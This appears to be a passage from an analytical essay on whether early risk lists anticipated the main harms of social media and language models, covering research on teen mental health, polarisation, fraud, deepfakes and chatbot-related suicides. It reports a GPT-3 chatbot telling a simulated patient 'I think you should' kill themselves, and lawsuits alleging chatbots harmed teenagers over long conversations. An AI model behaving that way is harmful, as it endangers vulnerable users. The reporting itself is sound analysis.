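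People were using social media for political manipulation by January 2010. Shortly before a Massachusetts Senate election that month, nine fake Twitter accounts sent 929 messages attacking one candidate in just over two hours. The computer scientists Panagiotis Metaxas and Eni Mustafaraj described the episode that year, mostly to other specialists. Evgeny Morozov's *The Net Delusion* (2011) had many more readers, but it was about dictatorships, and believing it would have done little to stop friends in a democracy from sharing false stories. The World Economic Forum included that danger in its annual risk report in January 2013, describing "digital wildfires" of false information.

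Governments had also begun to worry about incitement. During the English riots of August 2011, Prime Minister David Cameron told Parliament that he was considering whether to keep people off social media when they were plotting violence. A year later the Indian government blocked hundreds of web pages after doctored pictures helped start a panic in which thousands of migrants fled Bangalore and other cities.

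### Facebook arrives on campus

The harms now attributed to social media include mental illness in adolescents, false information, political polarisation, incitement and scams. The link to adolescent mental illness is the most researched and the most fiercely disputed.

Facebook opened to one group of American colleges after another between 2004 and 2006, while colleges were surveying their students about their health. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) used these surveys to compare the change in mental health at colleges that had just got Facebook with the change at colleges still waiting for it. They found that Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of losing a job. Students who were more likely to compare themselves unfavourably with others suffered more.

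This is good evidence that the harm is real, but Facebook was very different then. It had no News Feed for nearly all of the period studied, and no "like" button or smartphone app at any point in it. The students were also older than the children people now worry about most.

Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2020) tested the effects of quitting Facebook. They recruited 2,743 users before the 2018 American midterm elections and asked how much money they would want for giving it up for four weeks. Of these users, 61% would accept less than $102, and the researchers paid a randomly chosen group of them to quit for the four weeks. Quitting freed about an hour a day and raised well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. It also made people's political opinions less polarised, by 0.16 standard deviations, but reduced their knowledge of the news.

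A much larger experiment, conducted with about 35,000 people before the 2020 election and published in 2025, found smaller effects on mood. Six weeks without Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.06 standard deviations, and six weeks without Instagram improved it by 0.04. Women under 25 accounted for most of the Instagram effect.

### Haidt against Odgers and Orben

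The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media caused an epidemic of mental illness among teenagers. In American government surveys, the share of high-school girls reporting persistent sadness or hopelessness rose from 36% in 2011 to 57% in 2021. Haidt points to similar rises in other English-speaking countries at about the same time, when teenagers were getting smartphones with front-facing cameras. He attributes the harm to lost sleep, lost time with friends, broken attention and addiction.

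Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, replied in *Nature* that Haidt's claim of an epidemic caused by technology was "not supported by science". Studies that followed teenagers over time had found small or mixed effects, and some suggested that unhappy teenagers turn to social media more. She thought other causes, such as economic hardship and the opioid epidemic, deserved more attention.

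Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019) had analysed surveys of 355,358 adolescents in thousands of defensible ways, so that the result would not depend on a single choice of method. Use of digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06. Eating potatoes had a similarly small negative association with well-being. Haidt and the psychologist Jean Twenge objected that this analysis combined social media with television and boys with girls. They put the correlation for girls and social media alone at 0.15 to 0.2, which would explain 2 to 4% of the variation.

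Orben does not claim that the effect is zero. In 2022 she and colleagues used data on 84,011 people in Britain and found that heavier social media use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later for girls aged 11 to 13 and boys aged 14 and 15. Andrews says the recent evidence shows "modest negative effects".

Some of the disagreement comes from treating a small effect as a harmless one. As a rough guide, if social media lowered the mood of all American high-school girls by the 0.085 standard deviations found in the college study, and mood follows a bell curve, the share reporting persistent sadness would rise from 36% to about 39%. That is only a seventh of the actual rise, so on these numbers Haidt would be wrong about the main cause. But roughly 250,000 more girls would report persistent sadness, even though the effect would barely show up in a correlation.

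Haidt's best answer is that such studies miss effects on a group. A girl who quits Instagram alone may feel left out, but her whole school might benefit if everybody quit together. That could well be true, but nobody has run the experiment that would settle it. The college study partly captures the group effect, since whole campuses got Facebook at once, but it covers only the first few terms and can't show what ten years of use does to a child.

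### Polarisation and the 2020 election

Academic researchers worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, on a set of experiments around the 2020 American election. In one, they replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for three months, using samples of more than 20,000 people on each platform. People spent much less time on the sites, but their polarisation did not change measurably. In another, with about 23,000 Facebook users, they cut content from like-minded sources by roughly a third, which did not change political attitudes either. In a third, people who stopped using Facebook or Instagram for six weeks became hardly less polarised, unlike those in the 2018 experiment.

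These results make it unlikely that a few tweaks to the feed would make American politics less polarised. They are weaker evidence that social media never polarised anyone, because the experiments lasted only three months, the volunteers still lived among people whose feeds hadn't changed, and Meta was running emergency measures against false election claims at the time.

Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) studied nearly 5,000 users of X, formerly Twitter, and their results suggest another reason why turning off an algorithm may do little. Switching users to the ranked feed moved some of their political views to the right, but switching others away from it did not move their views back. The ranked feed had led people to follow new accounts, which they kept following after they left the feed. Neither switch changed how much people disliked the other party.

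Changing the content directly seems to work better. In 2025 Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues published an experiment in which a browser extension moved hostile partisan posts up or down the feeds of about 1,250 X users. After ten days this had changed users' feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. However, polarisation in the United States had grown most among older people, who used social media least, so cable television and politicians probably caused much of it.

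### Can anyone rank these harms?

The ranking is supposed to go by deaths where they can be counted. The deadliest episode connected with social media is the campaign that Myanmar's army began in August 2017 against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. Médecins Sans Frontières estimated that violence killed at least 6,700 people in the first month. Soldiers had spent years spreading hatred of the Rohingya through fake Facebook pages, and Facebook later admitted that it had done too little to stop such incitement. But the army had persecuted the Rohingya for decades before Facebook existed, and nobody knows how many of these deaths would have happened without Facebook.

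Suicide could outrank this or count for nothing. Among Americans aged 10 to 24, the suicide rate rose from 6.8 per 100,000 in 2007 to 10.7 in 2018, or about 2,500 extra deaths a year. If social media caused a quarter of that rise, it would kill about 600 young Americans a year and pass the Myanmar figure in eleven years. If Odgers is right that other causes explain the rise, the number could be close to zero. (The rise began in 2007, before many teenagers had smartphones, which fits Haidt's account badly.)

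Scams are the largest harm of social media when measured by money lost. Americans reported losing $1.9 billion in 2024 to scams that reached them through social media. According to a 2025 Reuters report, Meta had estimated internally that about a tenth of its revenue came from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta called the estimate rough and too broad.

Because the size of the mental-health effect is disputed, which harm of social media is dominant can depend on which of two respectable estimates is used. Crashes and ozone depletion, by contrast, are the dominant harms of their technologies under any reasonable estimate.

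### Orben's cycle of panics

Orben gave another reason for caution in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), where she argued that people react to each new medium in much the same way. In 1941 the American doctor Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. Parents and experts had earlier worried about novels, and later about comics, television and video games.

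When a new medium becomes popular with the young, adults blame it for problems they already see. Politicians ask scientists for answers. The scientists have no general theory of how media affect children, so they start from scratch and argue about methods for years. By the time they have decent evidence, children have moved on to something newer, and the cycle begins again. Worry about emotional dependence on chatbots now looks like another round of this cycle.

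If Orben is right, most such fears will be false alarms, and the strength of public concern is a poor guide to which ones are justified. People would have worried about social media whether or not it hurt anyone. But the cycle describes the people who worry, so we can't conclude from it that social media is harmless.

This also makes a "listed" score weaker evidence of foresight. If critics accuse every new medium of causing addiction and low spirits, those harms will be on the risk list for any medium that does cause them. If Haidt is right, the 2011 warning was correct, but making it took little foresight.

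### Verdicts and age limits

Courts and governments have acted while researchers still disagree. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman who said she became addicted to their platforms as a child, a day after a verdict against Meta in New Mexico, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). The trial judge refused to overturn the $6 million award, and Meta has appealed.

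*Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) reports that Meta settled a far bigger case with 47 states in August, a week after the trial began. The states had accused Meta of deliberately designing addictive features and hiding the damage from the public. Meta agreed to cap the time children can spend on its apps each day, stop notifications during school hours and check ages more thoroughly. It will pay the $17 billion over ten years, according to *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (Ruwitch, 2026). That is $1.7 billion a year, less than 1% of the company's 2025 revenue of $201 billion.

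A second Los Angeles trial ended during jury selection, when Meta and then Snap settled. By late November YouTube was close to a multibillion-dollar deal with school districts, according to Claims Journal's *YouTube Finalizing Multibillion-Dollar Settlement With Schools Over Social Media Addiction Claims* (2026).

The verdicts and settlements in these cases are weak evidence of how many children social media has made ill. A jury can be right that an app harmed one person even if the average effect is tiny, and a company may settle because a trial is risky and embarrassing. The documents released in these cases may be more useful to researchers than the verdicts.

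Australia went further and barred under-16s from holding accounts from 10 December 2025. Its online safety regulator surveyed more than 4,000 people and found that over eight in ten teenagers were still using social media three months later. Account ownership fell from 52% to 42%, according to Reuters' *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026). Most children aged 10 to 15 were using the platforms as often as before, and their parents knew less about it, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Study* (2026). The regulator blamed weak age checks. The government compares the law to a minimum drinking age and wants tougher enforcement.

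Researchers had hoped that Australia's ban would test Haidt's idea about everybody quitting together. So far it can't, because too few children have quit. If losing an account improved a child's mood by 0.1 standard deviations, a ten-percentage-point fall in account ownership would raise the average mood by only 0.01 standard deviations, which a survey of a few thousand people would almost certainly miss. A finding of no improvement would therefore be poor evidence that social media is harmless.

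### The scores under each reading

| If the dominant harm is | By 2011 (mass use) | By 2013 (end of introduction) |
|---|---|---|
| Mental illness in adolescents | listed | listed |
| Incitement to violence | listed | listed |
| Scams | listed | listed |
| Polarisation | listed | listed |
| False information | stated but unlisted | listed |

People had identified scams as a risk of the internet by 2001, and Cass Sunstein had identified polarisation as another. Incitement is a doubtful case because David Cameron was talking about rioters, not an army, so it gets the more favourable score.

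The score for mental illness might stay the same even with an earlier cut-off. An earlier date could exclude the pediatricians' warning, which came only months before the 2011 survey that marks mass use. But the 1998 study of Pittsburgh families, which linked internet use to depression, had already made the front page of *The New York Times*, and a reader who believed it would have been wary of MySpace.

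## Language models, from 2018 to 2026

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns to predict the next word in a text. Unlike the makers of leaded petrol or the first social networks, the companies developing language models published long lists of possible harms before most people had tried one.

OpenAI first gave outside developers access to its GPT-3 model in June 2020, so the introduction period won't end until 2030. All the scores are therefore provisional, and the technology's largest harm may not have happened yet. Language models are already in mass use. In an Elon University survey in early 2025, 52% of American adults said they used them.

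### The bomb in the cleaning robot

In February 2017 specialists in AI, drones, computer security and terrorism met in Oxford to discuss how people might use AI to do harm. Their conclusions came out a year later in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), a report with 26 authors. The report covered roughly the next five years and illustrated the dangers with short stories. In one, a robot carrying a bomb follows a ministry's cleaning robots into the building. It sweeps the corridors until it recognises the finance minister, and then it explodes.

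Some of the less dramatic predictions were very good. A scammer at the time could send one crude message to a million people or spend days researching a single rich victim. Brundage and colleagues expected AI to remove this trade-off by writing personal messages in bulk. They also thought chatbots might win people's trust over long conversations and "perhaps eventually masquerade visually as another person in a video chat". In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes (AI-generated imitations) of senior colleagues.

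The report covered only deliberate attacks. It left out accidents, biased software, mass unemployment and the indirect effects of ordinary use, partly because other researchers were already studying unintended harm. It warned that people would undoubtedly invent malicious uses that nobody at the workshop had thought of.

### The model that OpenAI held back

A year later OpenAI built GPT-2, which seemed to bring some of these dangers closer. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages, and it could write several coherent paragraphs on a familiar topic about half the time, though it sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) named four malicious uses: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake social media posts, and spam or phishing (tricking people into revealing passwords or sending money). The company held back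 the full model and released one about a twelfth of the size.

The same announcement listed useful products the technology might lead to, including "more capable dialogue agents", but did not mention any danger in talking to one.

OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August 2019 and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how, in the nine months before the full release, the company monitored online forums where people had organised disinformation and harassment. Some users discussed misusing GPT-2, but most of them seemed to know little about machine learning and to have picked up the idea from the news. These discussions had died down by mid-May. By November the company had found "minimal evidence of misuse", though it admitted that it couldn't see what governments and skilled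 criminals were doing. Students had also built their own copies of GPT-2, and one group had published theirs.

This doesn't mean the fear of disinformation was mistaken, because GPT-2 was hard to steer and producing convincing text with it still took a lot of human work. Solaiman and colleagues thought a serious threat would come when somebody offered the public an easy way to generate text in bulk, but they found it hard to predict when that would happen. OpenAI began offering such a service seven months later, with rules on its use and a waiting list.

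### Twenty-one risks

In March 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues presented *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which covered harms beyond malicious use. They warned that large models used a lot of energy and picked up prejudices from the web. They also argued that people read meaning into fluent text even when it comes from a program that understands nothing. Gebru had lost her job at Google in a dispute over the paper, which brought it far more readers than most computational linguistics papers get.

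The fullest early list came out that December. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, a report by 23 researchers mostly at the AI company DeepMind, described 21 risks in six groups:

- discrimination and toxic language
- leaks of private or dangerous information
- false information, including bad medical and legal advice
- malicious uses, including disinformation, fraud, malware and surveillance
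- harms from conversation, such as trusting a chatbot too much because it seems human
- damage to jobs, creative work and the environment

The paper marked each risk as observed or anticipated. It also warned that a model that is right 99% of the time may be more dangerous than one that is right half the time, because people will come to rely on the first.

Weidinger and colleagues left out models that work with images as well as text, and any risk that depended on abilities several years away. They also expected to have missed some risks that would become visible only with time. Even so, their list of 21 risks covers almost everything people complained about in the first years after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. But a list this broad doesn't show which risk deserves the most attention.

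### "Different forms than we feared most"

OpenAI designed its first rules and detection systems mainly around misleading political content and malware. Its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company then caught hundreds of people trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes. OpenAI had not foreseen some of these purposes, and others it had foreseen were far more common than it expected. The paper's two examples are spam for dubious medical products and role-playing of racist fantasies.

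The choice of priorities made OpenAI's safeguards less effective. Earlier propaganda campaigns had used people to write long, misleading articles, so OpenAI limited how much text GPT-3 could produce at a time. A trial then showed that the limit had little effect on how often customers broke the rules. Staff came to think that short posts spreading or promoting misleading content might be more dangerous. The company also had no clear policy on some kinds of misuse, so staff were slower to deal with them.

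OpenAI could count only the misuse it caught, and a competent propaganda agency would presumably hide better than someone advertising dubious medicines, so the review can't show that influence campaigns were rare. The review does show that a safeguard can fail against a harm its designers foresaw if they are wrong about how it will happen.

### What developers write on the label

Developers usually publish a model with a "model card", a page that describes what the model does and ideally what can go wrong. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) collected all 461,181 model cards on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, as of July 2024. Only 14% had a section on risks. Most of those sections contained only the website's unfilled template, so about 2% of all the cards described any risk. The researchers used a language model to extract the risks and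 found 2,863 after removing duplicates.

They compared the developers' risks with two other collections. The MIT AI Risk Repository gathers risks from published frameworks, mostly by researchers, and had 967 entries from 43 frameworks at the time. The AI Incident Database records cases where AI has reportedly caused harm, and had 869 incidents by January 2025. These are the shares for five of the seven categories:

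| Category | Developers' risks | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| False information | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human control | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Most of the risks the developers described fell into the other two categories, bias and toxic language (44%) and technical failures (37%). These categories also made up about half of the incidents, so the developers were worrying about real problems. But they mostly described faults they could find by testing the model themselves, such as poor performance in a particular language, and that kind of testing can't reveal harms like romance scams.

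Rao and colleagues conclude that both groups overlook malicious use. That is fair for developers, but calling it a blind spot for researchers seems too strong, because the gap between 17% and 22% is small. The share of entries is also a poor measure of whether a list covers a harm. One entry for "fraud" covers every kind of fraud, while ten entries on different kinds of bias may add little to what the first one covers. The percentages are better evidence of how much people write about each danger than of what they have missed.

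The comparison also gives every incident equal weight. The 869 incidents include a warehouse robot that burst a can of bear spray and injured some workers, an image search for "CEO" in which the first woman to appear was a Barbie doll, and a scam that took thousands of dollars from immigrants to Canada. And the database covers every kind of AI, while most of the models on Hugging Face are language models.

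### What a news-based record leaves out

Most entries in the AI Incident Database begin with a news story. To write one, a journalist usually needs an event on a particular day, a victim, and some reason to blame an AI system. The database is therefore more likely to record a fake video of a politician than a gradual fall in translators' earnings, because no single translator can show that AI caused the fall.

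A similar database for older technologies would have had the same problem. For electricity in 1925, it would have mostly listed accidents to linemen and mill fires, with little or nothing on deaths from power station smoke. For leaded petrol, it would have recorded the five workers who died in New Jersey in October 1924, but not the children who breathed exhaust for the next fifty years. A database for chlorofluorocarbons would have been nearly empty when Molina and Rowland published their warning.

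This is a likely reason for the low figures in the last two rows of the table. Rao and colleagues think researchers are right to give social harms and overreliance more attention than the incident record does, because such harms are slow and hard to trace. That is plausible, but the figures would look the same if researchers were exaggerating the harms. Measuring a slow harm requires surveys, wage data or health records that follow large numbers of people, which an incident database doesn't contain.

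### 575,000 Reddit posts

People complain online about many things that never reach a newspaper. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) collected 5.7 million posts from 1,000 Reddit forums, written between January 2025 and June 2026. The researchers, most of them at Google, used a language model to pick out 575,000 posts about harms from AI and sort them into 12 categories and 47 subcategories. They deliberately gave the model no existing list of categories to start from. Processing the posts cost about $3,500.

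The Reddit categories fully covered 13 of the 24 in the MIT repository and partly covered another 8. The three they missed were environmental damage, the concentration of power and the welfare of AI systems. Some people had posted about these, but too few to form a category. Over 70% of the posts were about something that had affected the writer personally, and few people can link a specific experience of their own to the concentration of power.

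The Reddit posts also contained more specific complaints that the repository lacked or had buried in broader categories:

- Delivery drivers described pay algorithms that they found unpredictable and deceptive.
- Office workers complained that managers had ordered them to use AI for jobs it couldn't do, then left them to correct the results.
- Some people discovered that companies were training models on their data without consent.
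- About 8,500 posts, or 1.5% of the total, expressed grief over an AI companion that a company had changed or withdrawn.

The largest bursts of posts about grief came in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model with GPT-5, and in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o for good. A smaller burst came in October 2025, when the chatbot company Character.AI restricted users under 18 in order to protect them. A measure against one harm of chatbots can therefore cause another.

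These counts are rough, because only 70% of the posts the model selected were about harm from AI when the researchers checked a sample. The true total may be nearer 400,000. Ordinary frustration with the product was by far the largest category and applied to 45% of the posts. Reddit's users are also younger, more often male and more often American than the general public. The method is best at finding a new complaint quickly, and much weaker at showing how many people have it or how badly it affects them.

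### Suicide and emotional dependence

People knew about the danger of becoming attached to a chatbot long before language models. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements into questions. Weizenbaum was alarmed by how seriously users took it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he wrote that brief use could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Someone who fully believed this would have been very careful about offering chatbots to lonely or disturbed people. The book was widely read, so emotional dependence counts as listed.

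Early lists of the possible harms of language models treated self-harm mainly as a problem of bad answers. Weidinger and colleagues cited a 2020 test in which medical practitioners asked a GPT-3 chatbot whether a made-up patient should kill themselves, and it replied, "I think you should." They also pointed out that a model could harm a suicidal person by giving accurate information instead of suggesting a helpline. A developer who took these warnings seriously would have tested the model with dangerous questions and fixed the replies.

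Recent lawsuits allege harm that developed over months of conversation with chatbots. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intimate conversation with a Character.AI chatbot. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who had confided in ChatGPT for months, died in April 2025. After Raine's parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, a weakness that a test of single answers would not have found.

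OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. With 800 million users, that was about 1.2 million people. Many of them would have been suicidal anyway, and having something to talk to may have helped some, so the estimate is weak evidence of how many deaths chatbots cause or prevent. On Reddit, Rowe and colleagues found 19,100 posts about dependence and 5,393 about severe mental health crises and self-harm. The second figure is bound to be too low, because the people who suffered the worst harm can't post about it.

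### Sexual deepfakes and fraud

Sexual deepfakes appeared before the lists, in late 2017, when Reddit users began posting pornographic videos with other people's faces swapped in. Brundage and colleagues mention them as an early sign that people might stop trusting video, and describe how websites tried to remove them. The passage does not mention the harm to the women whose faces appeared. In 2019 the security firm Deeptrace counted nearly 15,000 deepfake videos online, 96% of which were pornography made without consent.

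Virginia made it a crime to share sexual deepfakes that year, so they score as "listed" by 2021. But the law responded to a harm that had already begun, which takes less foresight than predicting one. The harm was also missing from both the 2018 report, which was about threats to security, and the 2021 report, which left out images. It has since become much easier to inflict. Rowe and colleagues found 14,929 posts about deepfakes and similar abuse, most of them about sexual images. Some came from people who became targets after a popular AI tool let its users remove the clothes from people in photographs.

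Fraud was on nearly every list of predicted harms from the start. The 2018 report explained how it would work, the GPT-2 announcement included phishing and impersonation, and the DeepMind researchers listed it separately. But it usually appeared beside or below disinformation, which now looks like the wrong order. In the incident database, fraud and targeted manipulation make up 15% of incidents, while disinformation, surveillance and large-scale influence together make up 7%. On Reddit, there were 16,076 posts about fraud and 2,087 about political disinformation.

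That ratio probably exaggerates the difference, because people who lose their savings generally find out, while someone who changed their vote because of a fake article may never know. A better comparison needs evidence on how influence campaigns affect their audience.

### Can AI change people's politics?

Since 2024 OpenAI has repeatedly announced bans on accounts behind covert influence campaigns. Its first such report, in May 2024, covered five campaigns run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel. OpenAI saw no sign that any of them had gained a much larger audience by using its models.

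The main fear in 2019 was that language models would produce cheap text in bulk, which is of little use to a propagandist without readers. AI may help more with older kinds of deception, such as forging a document or attributing a false story to an invented journalist. OpenAI may also have missed the most effective campaigns.

Experiments show that a conversation with a chatbot can shift people's political opinions by several percentage points. But the volunteers in these experiments agreed to have the conversation, while most people who come across a propaganda post can scroll past it.

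Even a shift of one point could decide a close election if a company or government achieved it across a whole country. So the fear of mass manipulation is reasonable, and the ability people feared in 2019 now exists. But so far there is much better evidence of harm from fraud and sexual deepfakes.

### The right list with the wrong weights

A scenario set can include every important harm and still send most of the effort to the wrong place. Suppose that fraud will do 90 units of damage and disinformation 10, but a company expects the reverse and divides its safety budget accordingly. Suppose also that spending the whole budget on either harm would prevent all of it, and spending a tenth would prevent a tenth. The company would prevent 9 units of each, or 18 in total. With the weights the right way round it would have prevented 82. (The numbers are invented, and real safeguards often work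 against several harms at once.)

The scoring rule can't detect this kind of mistake, because it measures only whether a harm was on the list. By that standard the early lists did very well. Even grief for a discontinued companion was described early. Ted Chiang's prize-winning 2010 novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* is about people who raise digital creatures and struggle to keep them alive after the company that made them closes. In early 2023, newspapers reported similar grief among users of the companion app Replika, many of whom felt that they had lost a partner when the app removed erotic role-play.

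Nobody can yet name the dominant harm with confidence. If chatbots caused the deaths in the lawsuits, suicide would rank first for now, because harms are ranked by deaths first. Otherwise, fraud is the strongest candidate, based on money lost. Both were on the lists by 2021, but a larger harm that no database records may be building up. The first column below uses the end of 2021 as an interim date because the introduction period has four years left.

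| Harm | By the end of 2021 | By 2025 (mass use) |
|---|---|---|
| Mass disinformation | listed | listed |
| Fraud and impersonation | listed | listed |
| Sexual deepfakes | listed | listed |
| Encouragement of suicide | listed | listed |
| Emotional dependence | listed | listed |
| Grief for a discontinued companion | stated but unlisted | listed |

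## Why diffuse harms are missed more often than accidents

Early risk lists included acute harms such as electric shocks, electrical fires and car crashes, but not diffuse ones such as power station smoke, photochemical smog and ozone loss. Diffuse harms are hard to detect once they have begun, but it is less obvious why they should be hard to predict, since a harm can be predicted before anyone suffers it. The likely reason is that people expect new technologies to do the kinds of damage they have seen before. Insurers in 1881, for example, already knew what fire could do to a mill. If nobody noticed the diffuse harms of older technologies, nobody would think to look for similar ones in a new technology.

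### Small risks and a billion users

Companies usually test a product on far fewer people than will eventually use it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the "rule of 3", which drug researchers use when a trial finds no cases of a side effect. If each person's risk is p, the chance that none of n people has the side effect is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is below 5% only when p is more than about 3/n. If a trial of 1,000 people finds no cases, researchers can therefore rule out only risks above about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. A 0.3% risk would affect about 3 million people among a billion users.

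In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. A random sample of 1,000 users would contain none of them about half the time. (Like OpenAI's figure for suicidal users, this one doesn't measure how much harm ChatGPT causes.)

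The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose pointed out that more cases of a disease can occur among many people at a small risk than among a few at a high risk, as *Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine* notes. Suppose a chemical causes a disease in one in ten of the 1,000 people who make it and one in 10,000 of the 100 million who buy it. That is 100 cases among the workers and 10,000 among the buyers. An inspector would find the workers' cases first and might well think there were no others.

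### Slow build-up and late illness

Some harms grow even when the activity behind them stays the same. Suppose factories release E tons of a gas every year, and the gas lasts an average of τ years in the air. After t years, the amount in the air is:

stock = E × τ × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

The stock eventually levels off at E × τ, when as much gas breaks down each year as the factories release. With a lifetime of 100 years, close to NOAA's figure for CFC-12, the stock reaches 1 − e^(−10/100), or 9.5%, of its final level after 10 years, 39% after 50 years, and 63% after 100 years.

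If the damage is proportional to the stock, someone who measured it at the end of the introduction period would see less than a tenth of the damage the same emissions would eventually cause. By contrast, if the wiring and the number of users stay the same, electrocutions kill about as many people in the tenth year as in the fiftieth.

Even highly educated people often reason badly about build-up. In a series of experiments, Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2009), in *Why Don't Well-Educated Adults Understand Accumulation?*, found that many assume a stock follows the same pattern as the flow into it. They would expect steady emissions, for example, to produce a steady amount of gas in the atmosphere. Misread graphs and lack of motivation did not explain the error.

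Illness can also lag behind exposure. Mesothelioma takes about 40 years to appear, so asbestos could hardly have caused a noticeable number of cases in its first ten years of use, however dangerous it was. The delay is more misleading when use is growing. If exposure grows by 5% a year, it is seven times as high after 40 years, so a researcher who correctly counted every death from such a disease would see only a seventh of the deaths that present exposure will cause.

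### Fifteen million people in each group

When a lineman burned to death above a Manhattan street in 1889, his death alone was enough to identify electricity as the cause, because very little else kills people that way. A small rise in deaths that were already common is much harder to explain.

Suppose people have a 1.00% chance of dying in a given year, and a pollutant raises it to 1.01%. Researchers want to detect this by comparing a group who breathe the pollutant with a group who don't. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give a standard formula for the number of people needed in each group:

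n = [1.960 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two risks and p̄ is their average. The 1.960 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With p₁ = 0.0100 and p₂ = 0.0101, both square roots come to about 0.141, so:

n = (2.802 × 0.141)² / 0.0001² ≈ 15.6 million

The two groups would need to total more than 31 million people. About 156,000 people in the unexposed group would die during the year, and about 1,560 more than that would die in the exposed group. If everyone in the United States breathed this pollutant, it would kill about 34,000 people a year, nearly as many as road crashes do.

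Harms that build up slowly are far harder to detect, because halving an effect quadruples the number of people a study needs. If a gas raises the risk to 1.01% only when it reaches its final level, the effect after ten years is less than a tenth as large. Researchers would then need about 1.7 billion people in each group to detect it.

In practice researchers would use death records, which can cover whole countries, but then the groups differ in ways other than exposure. Suppose smokers die at twice the rate of non-smokers, and 20% of one group smoke compared with 21% of the other. That difference alone raises the second group's death rate by 0.8%, nearly as much as the pollutant does. Collecting more records of the same kind wouldn't remove this error.

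*Sick individuals and sick populations* (Rose, 1985) describes a worse problem, which arises when everyone is exposed. Everyone in Scotland drinks soft water, so comparing Scots with and without heart disease can't show whether soft water contributes to it. Researchers saw the possible link only when they included regions with harder water. Rose argued that if everybody smoked 20 cigarettes a day, lung cancer would look like a genetic disease. The harm from lead in petrol was missed for much the same reason, since typical lead levels looked normal.

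A diffuse harm is easier to trace when it is an unusual disease. Mesothelioma is so rare without asbestos exposure that 47 patients were enough to make a persuasive case that asbestos caused it.

### Who had a reason to look?

Fire insurers wrote rules for electric lighting in 1881 because they would have to pay for the fires. Nobody faced similar claims for the harm done by smoke. Life insurers lost money when bad air killed policyholders early, but they couldn't tell which deaths those were, and their competitors' customers breathed the same air. No profession was responsible for smoke's effects on health either, since electrical engineers dealt with wires and smoke inspectors mainly with soot.

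Lawsuits are also a weak incentive. Civil courts in Britain and the United States generally require proof that a product more likely than not caused the injury. The pollutant in the example caused only about one in a hundred of the deaths in the exposed group, so no family could show that it caused their relative's death. A victim relying on statistics alone can meet the standard only if the exposure more than doubled the risk.

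Sellers have a reason to dispute any harm, but diffuse harms are easier to dispute, and competitors may have no reason to expose them. Thomas Edison publicised deaths from alternating current because he sold direct current, but once nearly every petrol company sold leaded fuel, none of them gained by criticising it. These incentives explain slow recognition better than they explain a lack of foresight, since a company can dispute a harm only after somebody has described it.

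People also find new uses for a product, and other systems grow up around it. A gas that mostly stays sealed inside a refrigerator is all released when it is used in a spray can. In *Managing Technological Hazards*, the geographer Robert Kates gives examples from the 1970s and 1980s of diseases that spread through a mix of behaviour and technology, including toxic shock syndrome from superabsorbent tampons and Legionnaires' disease from air conditioning systems. But both illnesses were acute, so changes in use make accidents hard to predict too. These changes probably matter more for diffuse harms, which take longer to develop and leave more time for uses and surrounding systems to change.

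### Merton's five causes

The sociologist Robert Merton set out a general explanation in a 1936 paper, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*. It gives five reasons why people fail to anticipate the results of what they do:

- Ignorance. Merton thought this was often reasonable, because finding things out takes time and people have to act.
- Error, especially assuming that what worked before will work again.
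- The "imperious immediacy of interest", where people want a result so much that they don't consider what else might follow.
- Basic values, where people feel obliged to act whatever the consequences.
- Predictions that change behaviour and so prevent themselves from coming true.

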